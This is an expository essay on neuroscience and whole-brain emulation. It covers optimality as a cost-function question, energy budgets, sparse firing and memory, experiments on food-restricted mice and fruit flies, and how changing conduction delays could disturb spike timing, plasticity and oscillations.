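The lowest figure in each column is the best. A has the smallest product and therefore carries the most information, even though it carries none about the vertical position. B has the smallest total uncertainty, and C does best when large errors count for much more than small ones. A researcher who found any of the three in an animal could therefore call it optimal. Almost any trait is optimal for some cost function, the formula that specifies what a system should minimise.

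The problem also affects Simon Laughlin's classic 1981 finding that certain cells in the blowfly's visual system respond to contrast almost exactly as they would if they were maximising information. Park and Pillow reanalysed his data and got a better fit by assuming that the cells minimise the average square root of the error. The typical gap between prediction and measurement fell from 0.051 to 0.015 across ten data points. The better fit might only reflect a more flexible theory, but the result is more convincing because Schaffner and colleagues later derived the same cost function in a different way, by working out how an animal could earn the most reward from repeated choices.

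A model can also leave out a benefit. Koren and Panzeri discuss neurons in the cortex whose activity tends to rise and fall together, which often reduces the information the group carries. These correlations would count as a defect in a model that scores only accurate encoding. Yet in recordings from mice making perceptual decisions, the correlations were stronger when the mice chose correctly. One likely reason is that a neuron adds up its inputs over a short time, so spikes that arrive together are more likely to make it fire. Removing the correlations from an emulation might therefore improve the encoding but make the emulation's decisions worse.

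### Optimality as a statistical hypothesis

Real neurons rarely match an optimum exactly, so researchers also have to decide how close is close enough. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, turn this into a statistical question. They start with a measure of how useful each setting of a neuron's parameters would be, *U(θ)*, where *θ* stands for the parameters. Before looking at the data, they assign each setting a probability:

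*P(θ)* is proportional to *e^(βU(θ))*.

*β* is the strength of optimisation. If it is zero, every setting is equally likely, so the theory of optimality makes no predictions. As *β* increases, probability concentrates on the most useful settings. The researchers can then find the value of *β* that makes the measurements most probable.

Suppose a neuron has three possible settings, with usefulness 0, 1 and 2. If *β* = 0, each setting has a probability of one third. If *β* = 2, the probabilities are about 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%. The best setting is therefore 2.6 times as likely under *β* = 2 as under *β* = 0, and the worst is 21 times less likely. If ten independent neurons all have the best setting, the evidence favours *β* = 2 over *β* = 0 by about 14,000 to one.

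To test whether a trait is a compromise with energy use, a researcher could compare a measure of usefulness that includes a penalty for energy use with one that doesn't. The comparison would show how strongly the data favour one measure over the other, even if the neurons were not perfectly optimal. But this method tests only the measures that researchers have specified. It also cannot distinguish between settings that are equally useful, such as all the exponents below 3 in Tatsukawa and Teramae's model without an energy penalty.

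*Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* suggests also testing whether a goal inferred under one set of conditions predicts how the neurons respond under another. For a trait that energy may have limited, the obvious condition to change is the food supply.

### Restricting a mouse's food

Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, restricted male mice's food so that they fell to 85% of their starting weight over two to three weeks. Other males ate as much as they liked. Before most of the recordings, the researchers let all the mice eat until full, to study the effects of long-term scarcity rather than immediate hunger.

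The researchers recorded neurons in the visual cortex while the mice watched films of natural scenes. When an excitatory signal reaches a neuron, a current of sodium flows in, and the cell uses energy to pump the sodium out again. These currents were 29% smaller in the food-restricted mice, which reduced the energy needed for pumping by the same proportion. Excitatory currents account for about 57% of the energy the brain's grey matter uses for electrical signals, so the same reduction throughout the grey matter would lower that energy by about a sixth if nothing else changed. The researchers also measured ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, and confirmed that the visual cortex was using less of it.

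Yet the neurons fired as often as before. Their electrical resistance had risen by 22%, so a given current changed their voltage more. With 71% of the normal current, the voltage change should have been about 87% of normal (0.71 × 1.22), close to the measured 83%. The neurons' resting voltage had also moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the firing threshold, so a smaller voltage change was enough to make them fire.

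These adjustments made the neurons less precise. With the resting voltage closer to the threshold, small random fluctuations were more likely to set off a spike. A neuron that normally responds to lines near one particular tilt now responded to a 32% wider range of tilts. From the neurons' activity, the researchers could still distinguish an outdoor scene from one inside a cage, but they were worse at telling similar scenes apart.

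The mice's behaviour also changed, though the evidence is weaker. To escape from a pool, each mouse had to swim towards one striped pattern and away from another with a slightly different tilt. Food-restricted mice did as well as the others when the tilts differed by 10 degrees, but clearly worse at 7.5 degrees. At 5 degrees, where both groups found the task hard, the difference between them was not statistically significant.

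The brain's response depended on leptin, a hormone that fat cells release in proportion to body fat. When the researchers gave food-restricted mice enough leptin over ten days to restore its normal level, the neurons became as precise as those of well-fed mice, without extra food. The neurons had evidently been responding to a signal that fat stores were low. An emulation's simulated blood might contain too little leptin, and its neurons could then stay in an energy-saving state however much electricity the computer had.

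Female mice reacted less. After the same proportional weight loss, their leptin fell by 28%, compared with 72% in males. Their visual cortex used 12% less energy, compared with 24% less in males, and a related measure of how selectively its neurons respond to tilt fell by 13%, compared with 27% in males. Neither visual cortex change was statistically significant in females, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect in them or to compare the sexes directly.

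When an experiment like this tightens a constraint, a trait that shifts is probably part of a compromise with it. A trait that stays the same may be a functional optimum, but it may also be one that an animal cannot adjust during its lifetime. By this standard, the precision of vision in male mice depends on energy. When food was scarce, some properties of the neurons changed but firing rate stayed the same, although many people would expect it to fall.

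Even for precision, though, the experiment only compared mice that were short of food with well-fed mice, and leptin only restored precision to normal. Energy may limit precision only when food is short, in which case the normal value could already be a functional optimum. To find out, researchers would have to give well-fed mice more energy than they could get from eating and see whether they became more precise. They would also have to change the trait directly to learn what depends on it, as others have done with the neurons fruit flies use to tell odours apart.

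### Rewiring a fly

In a computer model, researchers can break a constraint that no living animal could escape. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) did this with the constraint on connection length in a fruit fly's brain. They started from the fly's real wiring diagram, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses, and added a model of its eye. An image activated the light-sensing cells, and activity spread through the network in three steps. The model's answer came from the Kenyon cells, neurons that help flies learn and make decisions. Training could change the strength of each connection, up to a limit set by its number of synapses, but could not add connections.

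The researchers then made four rewired versions and trained each the same way as the original. They estimated the resources a connection requires by multiplying its number of synapses by the straight-line distance between the two cell bodies.

| Version | How the researchers rewired it | Total wiring length | Accuracy on shapes and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Gave each neuron random targets at any distance | Much greater | Higher than the fly's |
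| Connection-pruned | Deleted connections from the unconstrained version until its total length matched the fly's | Same | Higher than the fly's |
| Synapse-bin | Shuffled synapses among pairs of neurons about the same distance apart | Same | Slightly lower than the fly's |
| Neuron-bin | Kept each neuron's partners but reshuffled the number of synapses with each | About the same | Slightly lower than the fly's |

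Every version could tell blue from yellow almost perfectly, so that task did not distinguish them. In telling circles from stars, where guessing would score 50%, the fly's wiring scored 64% and unconstrained wiring 70%. The third task was to decide whether an image contained more blue or yellow dots. The fly's wiring scored 64% when one colour had one and a half times as many dots as the other, and 85% when it had five times as many.

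Removing the limit on connection length improved accuracy, which suggests that the fly's wiring is a compromise. If the real wiring had still been the most accurate without that limit, it would have looked like a functional optimum for these tasks. Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the fly's wiring is more accurate than the alternatives at the same wiring cost. That is true of the two versions that also kept the fly's mix of short and long connections, but the connection-pruned version was more accurate than the fly's wiring with the same total length and fewer, longer connections. Total length alone therefore cannot explain why the fly lacks such connections. The researchers suggest that long connections may also be harder for a developing brain to build.

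Some of the advantage may come from the model itself. Activity had only three steps to reach the Kenyon cells, and long connections work as shortcuts. These connections also added no delay in the model, though they would in a real fly. The researchers tested only one network of each rewired type, so nobody knows how much scores vary between random rewirings. Distance between cell bodies is also only a rough guide to wiring length in a fly, because many cell bodies lie at the edge of the brain, away from their synapses.

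### Changing one part of a finished brain

Each of these methods compares systems in which the other parts have had a chance to adjust. Insect species with wider lenses have also evolved visual systems that suit them. Koren and Panzeri optimised several properties of their networks together, and Tatsukawa and Teramae assumed the best possible decoder for every exponent. The mice had weeks to adapt to less food, and the researchers trained every fly network after rewiring it. When an operator changes one parameter in a finished emulation, the rest of the brain has had no chance to adjust.

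Padamsey and colleagues built a simple model neuron and gave it the weaker currents they had found in food-restricted mice. With no other change, it stopped firing normally. It fired normally again once they added the higher resistance and the shift in resting voltage. The weaker currents saved energy without silencing the cell only because these two other properties had changed with them.

Such combinations may be common. Bialek describes a network of 100 model neurons in which many changes to the internal connections do no harm as long as the output weights change to match. He and his collaborators found similar flexibility in models of several other biological systems. This flexibility could explain why healthy animals of the same species often have very different synapse strengths and mixtures of membrane channels. An operator who doubled one parameter alone could cause harm, even if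 another person's neurons already have the doubled value, because each person's other parameters may be compensating for the difference.

A more direct test would change the parameter in a model that has already learned something. Researchers could train the fly network to recognise shapes, then add long connections without changing the connection strengths it had learned. If its accuracy fell and recovered only after retraining, that would show that the rest of the network had depended on the old wiring. Retraining might also erase other things the network had learned, so researchers would have to retest its other abilities. In a human emulation, they would also have to check memories, temperament and values, which tests using tilted lines or counted dots can't measure.

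## Sparse firing, energy saving and memory

Most neurons in the cortex are quiet most of the time, which saves energy. But memory also seems to work better when only a few neurons respond to any one thing, and that could still be true if spikes used no energy.

### Few active neurons or low average rates

Strictly speaking, "sparse firing" means that few neurons are active at once, but the term can also mean that neurons fire slowly on average. If each of 100 neurons fires once in a second, all of them are active and the average rate is one spike per second. If one neuron fires 100 times while the rest stay silent, the average rate is the same but only 1% of the neurons are active. Both cases use about the same energy, because energy use depends mainly on the total number of spikes. For memory, the number of active neurons matters more.

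### The energy budget

Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated how a rodent's grey matter divides its energy among the steps of signalling. Most of this energy goes on pumping out sodium. For the spike itself, the estimate relied on measurements from the squid's giant axon, where four times as much sodium enters as the change in voltage requires. Later recordings showed that neurons in the mammalian cortex let in only 1.24 times the minimum. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, recalculated the shares:

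| Use of signalling energy | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Currents in the receiving neurons | 34% | 50% |
| Keeping the resting voltage | 13% | 20% |
| Releasing and recycling transmitter | about 6% | 9% |

The correction reduces the total by about a third, but firing still uses a lot of energy because each spike triggers activity in other cells. Howarth and colleagues assume that neurons fire four times a second, and everything in their 2012 budget except maintaining the resting voltage depends on that firing. Doubling the rate would therefore raise signalling energy by about 80%. If general upkeep takes a quarter of the cortex's energy, as they also assume, the cortex's total energy use would rise by about 60%.

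The energy needed for extra spikes varies across the brain. In the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, Howarth and colleagues calculate that doubling the firing rate of the large Purkinje cells from 50 to 100 spikes a second would raise signalling energy by only 8%. These cells are few compared with the tiny granule cells around them. Limited energy evidently doesn't require every neuron to fire sparsely.

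In human cortex the budget looks tighter. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, started from the measured glucose use of the cortex and subtracted upkeep and resting voltages, which left about 13% for pumping out the ions that spikes let in. Human neurons have longer fibres and more synapses than a rat's, so each spike uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many. The remaining energy pays for an average of 0.16 spikes a second per neuron, or one spike every six seconds. Lennie counts ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 a second, as a strong signal. If all the other neurons were silent, the share that could be strongly active at once would be

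0.16 / 50 = 0.0032, or about 1 neuron in 312.

This estimate is uncertain. Lennie used the squid figure, and replacing it with 1.24 would raise the average to about 0.22 spikes a second, or 1 strongly active neuron in 230. When he chose values that all lowered the energy needed per spike, he got 0.94 spikes a second, or about 1 in 53. Recordings usually show rates higher than 0.16, but Lennie points out that electrodes find busy neurons more easily than quiet ones. Busy regions also get more fuel. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50% when someone looks at a rich, flickering image, and he estimates that between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25 of its neurons could then be strongly active.

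Lennie suggests that the brain needs selective attention partly to allocate this energy. If so, an emulation might be able to attend to more at once. But an emulated person with only one body and one mouth would still have to choose between responses.

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided the energy budget by purpose instead. They estimate that the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation, which is roughly neurons combining their inputs, and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication, which includes spikes and transmitter release. The ratio depends on where they draw the line between the two, but it suggests that sparse firing mainly saves energy on communication. Computers have a similar imbalance. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures in which fetching two numbers from memory uses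 over 60,000 times as much energy as adding them.

### The most efficient fraction of active neurons

These budgets show how many spikes a brain has the energy to fire, but not how it should use them. It could, for example, have fewer neurons and keep more of them active. Levy and Baxter (1996) showed in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* that the code that can represent the most is generally not the best one when energy use matters too.

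The argument is easiest to follow with neurons that are either active or silent. Suppose each neuron is active with probability *p*, independently of the others. A silent neuron uses one unit of energy and an active one uses *r* units. The average information per neuron, in bits, is

*H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

and the average energy is

*E = (1 − p) + rp = 1 + (r − 1)p*.

Information is greatest at *p* = 0.5, where an observer has no way to guess whether a neuron will be active. Information per unit of energy, *H/E*, is greatest where a small increase in *p* would raise *H* and *E* by the same proportion, so that *H′E = HE′*. The slope of *H* is *log₂[(1 − p)/p]* and the slope of *E* is *r − 1*, which gives

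*[1 + (r − 1)p] log₂[(1 − p)/p] = (r − 1)H*.

After substituting for *H* and multiplying out, most of the terms cancel and leave

*log₂ p = r log₂(1 − p)*, or *p = (1 − p)^r*.

| Cost of an active neuron, *r* | Best fraction active, *p* | Bits per neuron | Energy per neuron | Bits per unit of energy | The same if half are active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.65 | 2.5 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
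| 100 | 0.033 | 0.21 | 4.3 | 0.049 | 0.020 |

Lennie estimated that a human neuron uses over 100 times as much energy firing ten spikes in 200 milliseconds as it does at rest, so the best fraction of neurons to have active at once is about 3%. If 3% of the neurons in each busy region were strongly active, the brain would have enough energy for only about a tenth of the cortex to be busy at a time.

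Sparse codes save energy by spreading information over more neurons. When an active neuron uses 100 times as much energy as a silent one (*r* = 100), each neuron in the most efficient code carries only 0.21 bits. It takes nearly five of them to carry as much information as one neuron in a code where half are active, but together they use only about 40% as much energy. Evolution could add neurons by growing larger brains, but an emulation starts with a fixed number. If its active neurons used no more energy than its silent ones, *r* would be 1 and the most efficient code would have half the neurons active.

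If spikes took no extra energy, this measure alone would therefore favour much denser firing. In practice *r* would probably stay above 1, because each extra spike takes some computation in an event-driven program. The measure also leaves out noise, and it scores neurons higher for producing many different patterns whether or not the rest of the brain can learn from them.

### Interference between memories

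In the simplest models of memory, a network stores a pattern of activity by strengthening the synapses between neurons that are active together. If part of the pattern occurs again, those synapses activate the rest. Two memories that share many neurons also share many synapses, so recalling one tends to bring back parts of the other.

Sparse patterns overlap less than dense ones. In a network of 10,000 neurons where half are active in each memory, two random memories share about 2,500 neurons, which is half of each pattern. If only 1% are active, each memory activates 100 neurons and two random memories share one on average.

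This makes a large difference to how many memories fit. The standard dense model, which the physicist John Hopfield published in 1982, has half its neurons active in each pattern and can store about 0.14 patterns per neuron before recall breaks down. For sparse patterns, with a suitable learning rule and firing threshold, the limit in a very large network approaches

*1/(2f|ln f|)* patterns per neuron,

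where *f* is the fraction of neurons active in each pattern. At *f* = 0.01, this is 1/(2 × 0.01 × 4.605), or about 10.9. A network of 10,000 neurons could then store about 109,000 sparse patterns, compared with 1,400 dense ones. The formula is accurate only when *f* is extremely small. At *f* = 0.5 it would give 1.4, ten times the true figure for the dense model, and it probably overstates what a simple learning rule can achieve at 1% too.

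Each sparse pattern also holds less information. A random pattern with 1% of neurons active contains about 0.08 bits per neuron, compared with one bit when half are active. On these figures, the sparse network stores nearly 80 times as many memories but only about six times as much information. Sparse firing is therefore better suited to a brain that needs to remember many separate experiences than to one that needs to remember a few in great detail.

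These calculations don't include energy. *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) cites a related result for another simple memory model, in which capacity is greatest when about log₂ *n* of *n* neurons are active. That is about 13 neurons out of 10,000, or 20 out of a million. But both results assume unrelated patterns, and real experiences often resemble each other in useful ways. Ramos and colleagues compared four methods of turning images into sparse patterns, all with the same number of active units. The methods that spread activity most evenly over the units, as random patterns would, tended to lose more of the information about which images were alike. The code that stores the most memories may therefore be a poor one for recognizing when a new situation is similar to an old one.

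### Blocking inhibition in fruit flies

The fly's Kenyon cells, which store memories of smells, allow a direct test of whether sparse firing helps an animal learn. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (Parnas, Manoim and Lin, 2024) describes one set of experiments in which an odour activated, on average, 59% of the neurons that carry smell signals to the Kenyon cells, but only 6% of the Kenyon cells themselves. When a fly gets an electric shock while smelling something, dopamine weakens the outputs of the active Kenyon cells, and the fly then avoids that smell. If another odour activates many of the same cells, the fly should avoid it too.

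One reason so few Kenyon cells respond is APL, a large inhibitory neuron with one copy on each side of the brain. The Kenyon cells excite it and it inhibits all of them, so the more active they are, the more strongly it inhibits them. Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, gave flies a protein that stops a neuron's output at 32 °C but not at 21 °C. Their genetic method put the protein at random into both APL neurons, one or neither, so the flies whose APL neurons still worked made a close comparison group. They tested 694 flies, then dissected each one to find out which group it belonged to.

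The similar odours were two mixtures of the same two chemicals, one in a ratio of 1 to 4 and the other 4 to 1. The dissimilar odours were one of these mixtures and an unrelated chemical. Brain imaging showed that blocking APL made the Kenyon cells' responses to the two mixtures broader and more alike, but did not increase the overlap between their responses to a mixture and to the unrelated chemical.

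Each fly smelled one odour while receiving shocks, and five minutes later chose between that odour and another. With APL blocked, flies learned to tell dissimilar odours apart as well as the comparison flies did. They did clearly worse with similar mixtures, but only at the temperature that blocked APL. Since they could still learn to avoid a smell, the block had not damaged learning in general. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the block might have impaired the flies in some way unrelated to sparse firing. Ruling that out would have required switching chosen sets of Kenyon cells on and off, which was not technically possible.

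In earlier studies, flies sometimes learned better than normal when their APL neurons made less inhibitory transmitter. Lin and colleagues found that this reduction increased the Kenyon cells' responses only modestly and did not make them less sparse. They suggest that stronger responses make a memory easier to retrieve, as long as the responses to different odours stay separate. So the normal amount of activity may not be best for every task, even though a large increase is harmful.

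The flies were already at 32 °C when training began and stayed there through the final test, so the block was in place both when they formed the memory and when they used it. Their difficulty therefore looks like a disadvantage of dense firing itself, at least for this task and this circuit, rather than a mismatch between an old memory and new activity. An emulated person would also have decades of old memories, and this experiment did not test how dense firing would affect those.

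The contrast between 59% and 6% also suggests that energy alone does not determine what share of neurons respond, since both kinds of neuron depend on the same animal's food. The contrast is not conclusive, because there are far more Kenyon cells than neurons of the other kind, so making most of them respond would take much more energy.

### Why extreme sparseness also fails

If sparse firing separates memories, its most extreme form would use a different neuron for every odour. A fly has about 2,000 Kenyon cells, so it could recognise at most about 2,000 odours this way. Using a different pair of cells for each odour would raise the limit to nearly two million.

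Relying on one neuron would also be fragile. Neurons don't respond identically every time, and a fly would miss the odour whenever that neuron failed to respond. If each neuron failed independently one time in five, ten neurons would all fail only about once in ten million encounters.

A memory also has to apply to similar things. The smell of ripe fruit varies from one piece to the next, so a fly that treated every variation as new would learn very little. Some overlap between its responses to similar odours lets it generalise. Parnas and colleagues describe flies that learned to avoid one odour. The flies could tell it from a similar odour when choosing directly between the two, but they avoided the similar odour when the alternative was unrelated. Making the responses completely separate might help the flies tell similar odours apart, but it might also remove their useful tendency to generalise.

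Experiments with fly larvae also suggest that a middle level works best. *Functional architecture of reward learning in mushroom body extrinsic neurons* reports that larvae learned less well both when researchers strongly reduced APL's activity and when they strongly increased it. Too much inhibition probably impairs learning because it silences the Kenyon cells altogether.

### Learning one task after another

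People keep learning for decades without losing most of what they already know. Artificial neural networks often forget much more, because training on a new task can overwrite the connections that earlier tasks needed. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting.

In *Joint sparse coding and temporal dynamics support context reconfiguration*, Shi, Che and colleagues (2026) looked for ways the brain might avoid this. They reanalysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of mice that had learned to sort striped patterns by the width of the stripes and then had to switch to sorting them by tilt, or the reverse. They listed the 100 most active neurons under each rule and found that 32% appeared on both lists, compared with about 61% in shuffled data. The mice evidently used different groups of neurons for the two rules. Because each list always contained 100 neurons, the comparison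 does not show how few neurons were active overall. It also does not show that the separation protected the mice's memory of the old rule.

Shi and colleagues tested that more directly in artificial networks. They compared conventional networks with spiking ones, whose units stay silent until their input reaches a threshold, using similar capacity and the same type of training for both. The spiking networks forgot less, and their advantage grew as the networks learned more classes of image. The groups of units they used for different tasks also overlapped less. Adding only a threshold to a conventional network, so that weakly driven units stayed silent, also reduced interference. Giving the units a memory of their recent activity did not help on its own, but it helped further when combined with the threshold.

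The separation had no clear effect on how well the networks applied old learning to related tasks, but the conventional networks often learned a new task better in the same number of training rounds. An emulation with denser firing might likewise learn new skills faster and lose old ones sooner. The size of any such effect in a person is unknown, because these were small image-sorting networks with one or two hidden layers, and human brains have other ways of protecting memories.

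### Raising firing rates in an emulation

Setting a model brain's average firing rate is easy. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) adjusted the strength of one type of excitatory synapse until the neurons in its networks averaged 7.6 spikes a second, to compare computing speeds fairly. Adjusting the firing rate while keeping a particular person's memories intact would be much harder.

Stronger excitation can feed on itself. Suppose each spike sets off an average of *g* further spikes elsewhere in the network. One spike from outside then leads to

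*1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)*

spikes in total, as long as *g* is below 1. If *g* is 0.8, the total is 5. Strengthening every excitatory synapse by 10% raises *g* to 0.88 and the total to about 8, and strengthening them by 20% raises the total to 25. At 25%, *g* reaches 1 and the activity grows without limit. A real brain has inhibition that increases with activity, which makes it more stable than this, but inhibition can fail to keep up. The result in a living brain is a seizure.

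Lin and colleagues note that models of Kenyon cells without inhibition have only a narrow, unstable range between silence and firing at almost everything. Inhibition that acts on all the cells lets them respond sparsely to a wide range of odours. The researchers also suggest, but did not test, that without this inhibition, activity circulating in the fly's memory circuits over several hours might grow uncontrollably.

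Runaway firing in an emulation would not injure tissue, and an operator could stop the emulation and restore an earlier copy. But if its synapses could still learn, the abnormal activity could change them before anyone noticed. A smaller increase in firing might be more dangerous because nothing would obviously go wrong. Extra neurons would fire each time the emulation recalled something, adding fragments of other memories. The person might confuse similar faces or events more often without knowing why.

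If an operator raises firing rates in an emulation that includes the brain's mechanisms for regulating activity, those mechanisms could undo part of the improvement, or change other synapses while doing so. When researchers artificially activated the APL neuron for four days, the fly's memory circuit adapted by weakening the extra inhibition and increasing excitation. Compensation for increased activity has limits, however. Parnas and colleagues report that Kenyon cells do not compensate for a complete loss of inhibition. When researchers gave each Kenyon cell more inputs, the cells became more active and the flies got worse at telling similar odours apart.

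If spikes took less energy, the safest way to use more of them would probably be to make the neurons that are already active fire more, without activating others. That could raise the average firing rate while keeping the fraction of active neurons low. Doubling every neuron's firing rate and halving the strength of every synapse would leave the average input to each neuron about the same. Because each neuron would receive twice as many smaller inputs, their total would vary less at random relative to its size, which might make the neurons more precise. But each neuron would have to produce twice as many spikes from the same input, so its response would need retuning, as would any learning rule that depends on the number or timing of spikes.

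There is good reason to keep firing sparse in areas that store memories, even if electricity is free. There is less reason to keep average firing rates exactly where they are. The need to save energy plausibly helped set those rates, although the food-restricted mice saved energy by weakening their synaptic currents and kept their firing rates the same. The flies with slightly weakened inhibition suggest that somewhat stronger responses can help. An experiment closer to an emulation's situation would train flies with normal inhibition, weaken it by different amounts afterwards, and measure how many of their old memories they can still use.

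## Conduction delays and the timing of spikes

A spike can take tens of milliseconds to cross the human brain. An emulation would store this delay as a number that is easy to change, but speeding up conduction could disrupt how the brain works. Neurons respond to when spikes arrive as well as how many arrive, and the brain has learned with its existing delays all its life.

### How much space speed takes

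An axon has to renew a spike along its length, unlike a copper wire carrying a current. Each stretch of membrane has to charge up before its channels open, and the current that then flows in charges the next stretch. A thicker axon has less internal resistance, so the current reaches further ahead. Myelin, the fatty insulation around many axons, keeps the current from leaking out, so the axon only has to renew the spike at gaps in the insulation.

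In myelinated axons, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter, as *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* notes. In axons without myelin, it rises only with the square root of the diameter. An axon's cross-section grows with the square of its diameter, so

cross-section ∝ speed² with myelin, and cross-section ∝ speed⁴ without it.

Doubling the speed of a myelinated axon therefore takes about four times the cross-sectional area, enough space for four of the slower axons. Doubling the speed of an unmyelinated axon takes about sixteen times the area.

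The cerebellum contains unmyelinated and myelinated fibres side by side. According to *Speed limits in the cerebellum* (2005), its unmyelinated parallel fibres are 0.2 to 0.3 micrometres wide on average and take an estimated 5 to 10 milliseconds to carry a spike along their length. Marmosets, cats and macaques also have some myelinated parallel fibres, which are 0.4 to 1.1 micrometres wide and take 0.5 to 1 millisecond. The myelinated fibres are about ten times faster and roughly three times as wide, whereas an unmyelinated fibre would need to be a hundred times as wide to gain the same speed.

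Myelin also reduces the energy needed for each spike, but maintaining it takes energy. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* points out that thicker axons with more myelin use much more energy even when no spike is passing. A fast connection that the brain seldom uses may therefore waste space and energy.

### Longer distances in larger brains

If every axon kept the same width as brains grew, delays would grow in proportion to distance. *Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling* (Wang, Shultz and colleagues, 2008) examined how far evolution had prevented this by measuring axons in mammals from shrews to whales. In larger brains, the white matter, which carries long-distance signals, contains fewer compact, slow, unmyelinated axons and more thick, fast, myelinated ones. The fastest axons carry a signal across the cortex in an estimated 1 to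 5 milliseconds.

Most axons are much slower. According to *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness*, most have a similar diameter in all species, and only a small minority are thicker in larger brains, too few to make up for the extra distance between the hemispheres. Large brains evidently have a few fast connections and longer delays on the rest. Limited space and energy would explain this well.

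Ringo and colleagues (1994), in *Time is of the essence*, proposed that these delays also shaped how the brain divides its work. They calculated that an average myelinated fibre between the left and right temporal lobes of a human takes over 25 milliseconds to carry a spike one way. A task that needed ten round trips between the two sides would therefore take at least half a second. Keeping all the neurons for such a task in one hemisphere would be quicker, and since related tasks share neurons, they would end up on the same side. Ringo and colleagues therefore predicted strongly specialised hemispheres in elephants and whales.

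Evidence from hand and paw preferences is mixed. *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals* notes that about 90% of people are right-handed and few are truly ambidextrous, whereas many rats, mice, cats and dogs have no clear preference, which fits the prediction. But relatively few marmosets lack a preference, even though their brains are smaller than cats' brains. Hand preference is also only a rough sign of how the hemispheres divide their work.

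Even if the proposal is correct, shortening the connections between an emulation's hemispheres would not undo their specialisation. It would remove the original reason for keeping language mostly on one side, but the neurons that process language would still be mostly on that side.

### A faster emulation and shorter delays

Running a whole emulation faster is a different change from shortening its axonal delays, although both make spikes arrive sooner by the clock on the wall. Suppose a spike takes 20 milliseconds to reach a neuron, and its effect there takes 10 milliseconds to fade:

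| | Original brain | Whole emulation runs ten times faster | Only the axonal delay is ten times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 20 ms | 2 ms | 2 ms |
| Time for the effect to fade | 10 ms | 1 ms | 10 ms |
| Ratio | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |

When every process in an emulated brain speeds up by the same factor, their relative timing stays the same. The same neurons fire in the same order, and the emulation has the same thoughts in less time. Izhikevich (2006), in *Polychronization*, simulated 24 hours of activity in a network of 1,000 neurons in six hours on an ordinary PC. A 20-millisecond delay still lasted 20 milliseconds of simulated time, so running at four times normal speed did not affect what the network did.

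However, the outside world doesn't speed up with the emulation. To a person running ten times faster than normal, a word that takes half a second to say would seem to last five seconds, and a robot arm would seem very slow. The operator would have to simulate a world that runs at the same speed, or slow the emulation down whenever it deals with ordinary people. These are serious inconveniences, but they don't disrupt the brain's internal timing.

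Shortening only the axonal delays does change that timing. A neuron might receive two signals together that used to arrive separately, or receive one before firing instead of after.

### Strengthening and weakening synapses

Many synapses change according to spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If a spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires, it may have helped cause the firing, and the synapse gets stronger. If it arrives shortly afterwards, the synapse gets weaker. In Izhikevich's model, a spike that arrives *t* milliseconds before the neuron fires changes the strength of the synapse by

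*+0.1 × e^(−t/20)*,

and a spike that arrives *t* milliseconds after it fires changes the strength by

*−0.12 × e^(−t/20)*.

Suppose a spike sets off at time zero and takes 20 milliseconds to reach a neuron, which other inputs cause to fire at 15 milliseconds. The spike arrives 5 milliseconds too late, and the synapse weakens. If an operator reduces the delay to 2 milliseconds, the same spike arrives 13 milliseconds before the neuron fires, and the synapse strengthens:

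| Delay | Arrival of the spike | Change in strength |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 5 ms after firing | −0.093 |
| 16 ms | 1 ms after firing | −0.114 |
| 14 ms | 1 ms before firing | +0.095 |
| 2 ms | 13 ms before firing | +0.052 |

A small reduction in delay can be riskier than a large one. Reducing the delay from 16 to 14 milliseconds turns the strongest weakening in the table into the strongest strengthening, while reducing it from 14 to 2 makes less difference. To predict the effect of a shorter delay, an operator would have to know when the receiving neuron usually fires.

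The effect also builds up. One pairing changes the synapse very little compared with the model's maximum strength of 10, but the same two neurons may fire together thousands of times. An emulation could pass every test on the day of the change and then gradually start responding to signals it had learned to ignore. Turning off learning would prevent this, but it would also stop the emulation from forming new memories.

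### Oscillations

Groups of neurons often become more and less active in a regular rhythm, and delays can help produce it. Imagine that inhibition pushes a group's activity back towards its usual level, but responds to the level the activity had *D* milliseconds earlier. If *x* is the difference from the usual level and *k* is the strength of the inhibition, then

*dx/dt = −k x(t − D)*.

Because the correction comes late, it continues after the activity has returned to normal and pushes the activity too far the other way. When *kD* equals π/2, about 1.57, the activity keeps swinging, and each cycle lasts four times the delay. A delay of 5 milliseconds therefore produces a 20-millisecond cycle, or 50 cycles a second.

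If an operator reduces the delay to 1 millisecond and changes nothing else, *kD* falls to 0.31. The activity then returns smoothly to its usual level and the rhythm disappears. Making the inhibition five times stronger would produce a rhythm again, but at 250 cycles a second, so adjusting the strength alone cannot restore the original rhythm.

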